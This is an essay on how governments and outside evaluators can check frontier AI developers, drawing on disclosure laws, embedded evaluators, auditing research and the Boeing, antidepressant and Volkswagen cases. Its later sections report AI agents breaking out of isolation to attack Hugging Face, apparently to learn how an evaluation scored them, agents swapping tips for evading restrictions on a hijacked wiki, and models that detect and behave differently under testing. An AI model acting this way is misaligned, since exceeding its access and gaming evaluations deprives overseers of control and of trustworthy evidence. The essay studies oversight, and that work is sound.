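In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned about "requirements that expose trade secrets", among other things. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. The trade-secret objection is weaker against the Code than against AB 2013, because the documentation form goes on request to officials, who must by law keep it confidential. The public gets the data summary, which the Act requires whether or not a developer signs the Code.

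### Security, burden and the limits of a mandate

Confidential reporting also creates security risks. An agency that holds every leading developer's incident reports and risk summaries is a better target for a thief than any one developer. The California Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may both pass the reports on to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. These risks are a reason to spend money on the agency's security and to keep the most dangerous details, such as an unfixed weakness in a safeguard, out of routine reports, but they do not justify withholding compute totals and costs.

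Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), complains instead about the number of state AI rules, which he compared to the tolls that medieval boatmen paid along the Rhine. But the three existing laws are so alike that a developer can largely write one framework for all of them, although the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. John Bailey's comparison of the three, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), by contrast, argues that SB 53 delivers only "disclosure of intentions" and that the vetoed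 SB 1047 would have done better on audits and on bans on unsafe releases. Both views can be right, because a law can provide useful information without doing much to prevent a catastrophe.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want public information about five things: the science behind AI progress, how well AI performs particular research tasks, how far each AI developer has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. They recommend legal mandates only for the last two. For the science, they would rely on employees pressing their companies to return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published the details of GPT-3.

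They stop there with the stated aim of recommending only steps that have low costs, that they are unlikely to regret, and that avoid creating a regulator someone could misuse. They don't expect publication to do much harm, because they think most of the leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures, so publishing them would barely alter the balance between the two countries. They do accept secrecy for particular breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A mandate to publish science would also be hard to write, because nobody can list in advance which findings will matter, and a company could comply by publishing trivial ones.

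Several of the facts that regulators lack fall into both categories. The total compute of a training run is a scientific fact about a model, and it also determines whether a safety law applies. The share of compute that goes to safety is a matter of both commercial strategy and risk management. Fist and Khan themselves want a federal agency to write guidelines on how companies should divide resources between making models more capable and making them safer. Without figures on how companies divide them now, the agency would have to guess at a reasonable share and could not check whether anyone was meeting it. A narrow duty to give such totals to a regulator in confidence would not affect the science, and would take developers little effort because they already keep the figures for their own budgets.

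The government has not volunteered information either. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would let federal officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the arrangement worked. Keeping the exact tests secret is justified, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass them. But that reason does not apply to which dangers the officials look for or what happens when a model fails. Without those facts, a state legislator cannot tell whether federal testing already does what her bill would require.

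## What a regulator needs besides documents

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted outside evaluators, even though its model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), a blogger who grades AI companies on their documentation took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

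Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much the choice of which threats to cover can matter. It covers AI autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company had left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Two months before the report, Amodei had given the threat to cybersecurity as his main reason for wanting binding rules.

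Even if a report were complete, a regulator would need someone able to evaluate it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In an updated review, METR wrote that from the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anyone could have read about the survey, but noticing its problems took some knowledge of survey research, not experience of training a frontier model.

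A regulator who suspects that a developer has left something out needs a way to check for herself, while one who misreads what she receives needs better staff. In the worked example of the cost records, frequent misreading made disclosure worthless.

### Expertise without the practice

Collins developed the idea of interactional expertise with the sociologist Robert Evans. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they contrasted it with contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work well enough to add to it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins had done this for about three decades with gravitational-wave physicists, without building a detector.

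To test the idea, Collins, Evans and their colleagues used imitation games, similar to the one Alan Turing proposed for machines. A judge who has some ability types questions to two people she cannot see, one who shares the ability and one who pretends to, and tries to work out which is which. In one set of games, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. In another, people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it alone, pretended to have it. The researchers expected the colour-blind players to do better because they had spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch. Judges usually could not pick out the colour-blind players, but they usually caught the players who were faking perfect pitch.

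Collins then played the pretender himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Nature reported in 2006 that seven could not decide which was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

These experiments were small, and the game tests only what people say. A player could pass by repeating a community's shared opinions, including its mistakes, which a regulator needs to be able to question. Thirty years is also far too long to wait. But a regulator needs to follow an explanation and notice when an answer avoids the question, not pass for an engineer. The laser scientists could answer visitors truthfully while leaving things out only because the visitors did not know what to ask.

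This kind of expertise is mostly enough for writing rules. A drafter who has talked with engineers at length will know to ask whether one saved version of a model is representative, even though she could not have trained the model herself. Checking compliance more often requires people who can do technical work themselves, such as designing a test or tracing an intrusion through computer logs. These people have contributory expertise, but in fields where many people outside the developers have it too.

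Some auditors think this is too optimistic. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. His point about access fits Collins's findings well. Matching every role would make each audit team a small copy of the developer, which is more than METR needed to find the flaws in Anthropic's survey. The requirement is more plausible for faults hidden in a training run, since an auditor who had never handled training data would probably have missed Hugging Face's shuffling bug.

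### Whether that expertise runs out

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), Rost argued that regulators of AI now rely on interactional expertise, which "starts to run out" as systems become more capable. He compared several ways of governing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. At the low end, statistical tools that advise judges on sentencing are hard to assess only because their makers keep them secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. At the high end are frontier models, which detected evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy in one study he cites. If a model behaves differently when tested, an overseer who has all its parameters and training logs may still not know what it will do in use.

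Rost also rated each arrangement on six qualities, such as accountability and the power to correct mistakes. He judged three of the six to be strained or failing for sentencing tools, one for the regulation of medical devices, three for the EU AI Act, four for the UK AI Security Institute, and all six for developers' voluntary commitments. Rost acknowledges that the trend depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. He was the only rater, and he could not separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions. Medical devices are more complex than sentencing tools, but they scored best because the Food and Drug Administration has legal powers and long experience.

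The ratings are a smaller problem than the argument's assumption that developers can judge their models better than regulators can. A model that recognises tests can mislead the engineers who trained it as easily as it can mislead officials, and regulators would not overcome this by learning to train models. Rost's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can certify a frontier model as safe, but it does little to justify preferring the developer's judgement to the regulator's.

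Rost names evidence that would count against his view, including a highly capable system that is hard to assess mainly because its owner keeps information secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes something close to such a case. METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Ordinary commercial secrecy therefore still limits what readers outside the company can assess. Some questions would have remained even without the redactions, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to combine it.

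Rost accepts that some powers don't depend on understanding. A regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works, but needs to know enough to decide when to give that order.

### The same code, applied differently

Skilled inspectors with the same written rules can still reach different verdicts. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tested this with the public health department of Seattle and King County, and reported the results in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). He randomly assigned half of the department's food-safety inspectors, who all enforced the same health code, to more than four months of peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant or shop together, scored it separately, and then discussed where they differed. The department used the disagreements in weekly sessions to find unclear parts of the code and write guidance on them.

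The inspectors disagreed 60 percent of the time when they looked at the same kitchen at the same moment. Ho also compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups did alone. Inspectors in the programme recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations, and their scores seemed to vary less between inspectors. The county made peer review standard practice.

The experiment shows that a code is incomplete until the people who apply it have compared cases, and that experienced staff may not notice how differently they read it. It does not prove that the inspectors were right, even though they found more violations and agreed more closely, because colleagues can come to share a mistake. A safety framework for frontier AI is far vaguer than a rule about refrigerator temperature, so two evaluators would probably disagree about it at least as often. A regulator that hired only one engineer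 for each developer, however brilliant, would never discover these disagreements.

A longer code would not fully solve the problem either. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight they gave written criteria in their models of human choices, the less the models captured preferences that the criteria left out. Inspectors who know their managers will judge them against a list may likewise stop looking for anything not on it.

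### Hiring and borrowing engineers

A government can get know-how most directly by recruiting people who have it. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following a task force with £100 million of initial funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and advertised salaries of up to £145,000. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American institute, now CAISI, started much smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety that year.

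At its average rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would have equaled the British institute's annual budget in less than a day and the American institute's in a little over two hours. A government could therefore pay many more engineers without spending much by the industry's standards, and the British institute's record suggests that some engineers will accept a fraction of what a developer would pay. The comparison doesn't show that either institute was too small for its work, because testing a model takes far less money than training one.

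A regulator needs both staff and legal powers. Rost points out that no law created the British institute, and that it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. A developer can stop cooperating at any time, and nobody has to tell Parliament if it does. California's Attorney General can subpoena OpenAI's records, but the state removed the agency that might have hired people to read them.

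Recruits can also favour their old employer because they still own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. American law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer who kept her OpenAI shares could not evaluate OpenAI's models. Habits of thought are harder to regulate than shareholdings. An engineer from a company that has always tested models in a certain way may regard that way as the only competent one.

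Secondment, in which an employer temporarily lends a member of staff, gets people into government faster but leaves them more closely tied to the employer, which keeps their job open and may pay their salary. In 2013 a committee of the British House of Commons criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending experts to the Treasury to help with new tax laws and then advising clients on those laws. Meta's offer of technical staff to the government would carry a similar risk. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a safer version, in which federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofit organisations, but not from companies. CAISI could use it to bring in academics who know the field, though few of them will have worked on the largest training runs.

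### Supervisors who stay

Nuclear and banking regulators have gone further and assigned officials to particular firms for years at a time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, with offices on the site, and moves them after at most seven years. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2015) gives the example of a supervisor asking a banker, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" No reporting form would include that question, and the answer is hard to prepare in advance.

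This arrangement addresses both omission and misreading. The supervisor chooses what to look at, and she learns how one firm works well enough to interpret what she sees. It suits an industry with a few large firms where trouble can develop between scheduled inspections. Assigning twenty supervisors to each of six frontier developers would take 120 people, close to the number of technical staff the British institute already had in 2025.

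Supervisors on site have sometimes missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost the bank more than $6 billion. The New York Times reported that none of the examiners was stationed with the unit responsible.

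Long contact with a firm also makes supervisors less independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how its supervisors worked. His 2009 report described a culture too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The usual precautions are to rotate supervisors, make them wait before taking a job at a firm they oversaw, and have teams examine the same question at several firms at once. Comparing firms also shows supervisors where their own standards differ, as Ho's experiment illustrates. Each precaution has a drawback. For example, when a supervisor rotates out after five years, her knowledge of the firm goes with her.

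### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators could publish without editorial control by Anthropic. The company reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

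Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for having evaluators work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so such a test could not have caught the problem. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors all internal use of the model.

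Anthropic began in October with METR, and six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and said the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic wanted evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and to be independent, which meant holding no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it. Accenture is independent in one sense, since it is too large to depend on any single AI developer. However, it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

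That would be hard to reconcile with the terms that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had proposed a month earlier in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under those terms, evaluators would have no other significant business with the company, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies would also admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where their conclusions differ, which would serve a purpose similar to that of the paired visits in restaurant inspection.

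OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Ten days later the company set out seven principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security weaknesses, which attackers could otherwise use, but it is less obviously justified when an assessor finds that the company broke its own policy.

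OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, with rules on what the team can see. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week job in which Transluce staff will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

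NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he thought the four organisations were well chosen and credited OpenAI for acting without being legally required to. Six people working for four months could examine one question thoroughly, but they could not monitor a company of thousands as a permanent team monitors a bank. Any model OpenAI began training after they left would not get that scrutiny.

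Critics of embedding auditors worry more about friendships with staff than about access. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

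Employee-like access may also change what an evaluator observes. Krywko reports on an August study in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who appears to be a laboratory employee could see slightly better behaviour than the public does. It would therefore help to test models under other identities too.

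Evaluators that depend on a developer's goodwill have a further reason to be lenient, and METR has been unusually open about this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and much private information. In return, METR let any of them withdraw without the public knowing, up until they approved the use of their information. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships affected these terms and some of its judgements. It contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

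The terms have since improved. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's August report under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic neither did so nor redacted anything. For the November assessment of its research, Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing parts. Readers now know when something important is missing, but they still have to take the evaluator's word for what it means.

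### An investigation with access

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can do when a developer lets them examine its records. METR published its report on 26 August, five weeks after the incident became public, and described it as brief. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions in its own systems but had no record of their reasoning.

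METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. So a rule that requires developers to isolate agents during tests also needs a way to check that the isolation works. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, not stealing the answers. This suggests that the developer's scoring method is part of the danger, and a law on stolen data would not address that. Amodei relied on the investigation when he argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage.

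People who had never trained a frontier model for OpenAI produced this account in a few weeks. It is good evidence that skilled readers with the company's files could understand much of what had happened. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can find problems nobody has pointed out, because METR knew which incident to investigate and OpenAI had agreed to the investigation. According to Nolan, OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode until outside researchers discovered it. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. The researchers who exposed that episode had no invitation from OpenAI and no announced incident to start from. In October METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

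Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She admits that METR did not release its prompts or code, but thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Companies learn from one another mainly through publications, because sharing detailed information privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, and it lets outsiders judge whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly to the developer. Cotra doubts that evaluators can yet do much auditing in the strict sense, because developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

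Her argument points to a limit in Anthropic's approach. The company wants its evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but a legislator who receives only the evaluators' conclusions will still understand less than either. A regulator could do better by receiving the unredacted evidence in confidence and employing someone able to assess it.

### Auditors by the end of the year

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, while an evaluator investigates what a model can do or how a company manages its risks. OpenAI presented its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thought this plausible. If so, a few teams on temporary contracts may be enough to satisfy the accord.

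On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. A firm with a long record in financial auditing might look like the safe choice but lack the skills the standards require.

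Who chooses and pays the auditor also affects what the auditor reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own auditors to measure pollution. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

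An AI regulator could copy the assignment and the central fund, with developers paying into the fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. Anyone with the right instrument will get roughly the same reading from a chimney, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. It would still be worth sending two teams, as Seattle did with its restaurants, because the regulator would learn which parts of the standard they read differently. There may not be enough qualified people for this. Sending two teams of six to each of six companies would take 72 evaluators, and the developers are trying to hire many of the same people.

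## Aircraft, antidepressants and diesel engines: three earlier tests

Companies in older industries have also had more skill than their regulators and have withheld facts from them. Investigators later established much of what each side had known in three cases: the Boeing 737 MAX, a generation of antidepressants, and Volkswagen's diesel cars.

### Why Boeing employees did the regulator's checks

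Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wings met the air. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. American law lets it delegate much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, partly because its own staff is small and partly because those employees know the product best. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this worked at Boeing, where about 1,500 employees acted as the FAA's representatives.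 The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to review new or safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Few people at the FAA could check that work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. The panel thought the office's engineers might have lacked the insight to judge the aircraft because they had taken so little part in certifying it. The FAA delegated work because it was short of expertise, but delegation also gave its engineers fewer chances to learn.

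### What Boeing knew and what the FAA received

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. In a steep, high-speed test turn, the control column slackened, but FAA rules require a smooth response. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

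| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, though Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 |
| June 2013 | Staff note that stressing MCAS as "a new function" could mean more certification and training work | Mostly a description of MCAS as an addition to an older system called speed trim |
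| December 2015 | One of the FAA's representatives asks whether a single failed sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing about this concern |
| 30 March 2016 | Programme leaders approve a redesign that lets MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 | No certification documents detailing the change, though flight-test staff learned of it |
| The same day, hours later | Boeing's chief technical pilot asks to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The request, which an FAA official unaware of the redesign grants |
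| June 2016 | Engineers discuss a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations and conclude that no requirement has been broken | Nothing about this concern |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that bear on MCAS | Both analyses, whose final approval the FAA then delegates to Boeing |

The redesign made a slow response much more dangerous. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a single activation would reach the original limit in just over two seconds and the new one in about nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the redesigned system would have moved the stabiliser a little over one degree. A pilot as slow as the one in the 2012 simulator test would have let the system reach the new limit, and it could then activate again. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times.

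Boeing's four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, which told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies behind those figures, and pointed to a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer. The FAA was therefore relying partly on a bad number of its own, but Boeing had a test result that contradicted it.

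Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and called it new, had reported its extension to low speeds, and had shown it to FAA staff on test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal MCAS's existence, but objects to how Boeing described it. An official inquiry, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, found that flight-test staff knew of the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not.

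### Whether the FAA lacked facts or skill

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported the international panel's findings that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the software. The evidence suggests that the withheld information mattered more than the lack of expertise.

The most important piece of withheld information was a test result. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but its own pilot had needed more than ten. An FAA engineer who knew about the test could have seen the problem without Boeing's experience. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on special issues in the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The panel also believed that staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate formal review. It thought this review would probably have found that the stabiliser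 could overpower the elevator, the surface with which pilots raise the nose. This is a judgement about what would have happened, but it comes from experienced regulators who had read the documents.

The FAA's lack of skill and staff made the missing facts harder to notice. Boeing described MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737, and had not updated some of them after the redesign. A more experienced office might have insisted on a single account. It might also have compared the MAX with an Air Force tanker on which Boeing had already installed a version of MCAS. The tanker's version could move the stabiliser only once per activation and used at least two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one at a time.

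Hiring Boeing's engineers would not have been enough, because the FAA in effect already had 1,500 of them as its representatives. Several knew about the slow simulator response but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. The representatives also depended on Boeing for pay and promotion, whereas resident supervisors at nuclear plants and banks work for the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied had perceived possible "undue pressure". Representatives had previously dealt directly with the FAA, but the arrangement introduced in 2005 put Boeing managers in between.

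Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If an FAA official had asked him about either point, he could have honestly given a wrong answer. An official who wants to know how a system works may therefore need to read its test records and speak to the people who built it as well as the executive who approved it.

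The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process required particular documents, but none for reporting a finding that undermined an assumption in one of them.

In other disputes the FAA had both the facts and the skill to judge for itself, but still deferred to Boeing. In February 2019 its engineers rejected Boeing's removal of some lightning protection from the wings of the 787, fearing it would make fuel more likely to ignite. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers overruled the engineers. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure, while the agency was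 deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had facts about antidepressants that most doctors lacked. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs at the agency, compared its records with what medical journals had published. His 2008 paper with colleagues, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

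The FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the rest, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials reported as positive, or 94 percent. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 positive, or 51 percent.

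Leaving out these trials also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' scores vary. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the published figure was about a third too high. Every drug still beat the placebo in the FDA's data.

Journal readers included many psychiatrists and statisticians as well trained as the FDA's reviewers, but the reviewers had more information than the published articles gave. Companies had to give the FDA each trial's plan, including the main measure of success and the method of analysis, before the results were known. Reviewers therefore knew which trials to expect, and could tell when a company stressed a measure that had turned out better than the one it had chosen. They also had the patients' data and could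 repeat the calculations.

Someone still needed the training to notice that an analysis differed from the plan and judge whether the difference was important, but that training wasn't scarce. The FDA's reviewers could assess the drugs without having discovered or manufactured any of them. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or journals had rejected them, so the study does not prove that companies hid every one.

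The FDA's knowledge did little for patients while it stayed in the agency's files. Its reviews were public in principle but hard to find and use, and doctors chose between drugs mostly based on journal articles. AI laws that send incident reports to officials in confidence could likewise leave regulators well informed while customers still see a selective record.

### Registering trials and reporting results

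In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of some trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Leading medical journals later announced that from 2005 they would publish only trials registered before patients enrolled. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage, and required many sponsors to post results within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors could be fined up to about $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million for a year's delay.

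Many sponsors did not comply. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had reported results for 64 percent of the trials, and had done so on time for 41 percent. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, which often lacked the staff to report. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

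Reporting seems to have improved anyway. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged half of them positive, almost the same proportion as before, and journals had published all 15. Of the other 15, seven were published with results that matched the FDA's findings, compared with about a tenth of such trials of the older drugs. The exaggeration in the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The study could not show that the new rules caused the change, since journals and companies were also under public pressure. But a register lets anyone notice a missing trial, even if the government never fines the sponsor.

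### Volkswagen's cars on the road

Officials had much less information about Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, was studying why European diesels emitted much more on the road than in official tests. American limits were stricter, so the council expected diesels sold in the United States to be cleaner. It paid engineers at West Virginia University about $50,000 to check this on two Volkswagens and a BMW.

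The university's engineers knew how to measure exhaust, although they had never built a Volkswagen engine. In 1998 American regulators caught several engine makers using software that reduced emissions mainly during official tests, and the engineers' laboratory then developed equipment for testing lorries on the road. For the new study they put a portable gas analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe, and drove through cities and hills and on motorways in California. They also drove one of the Volkswagens from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

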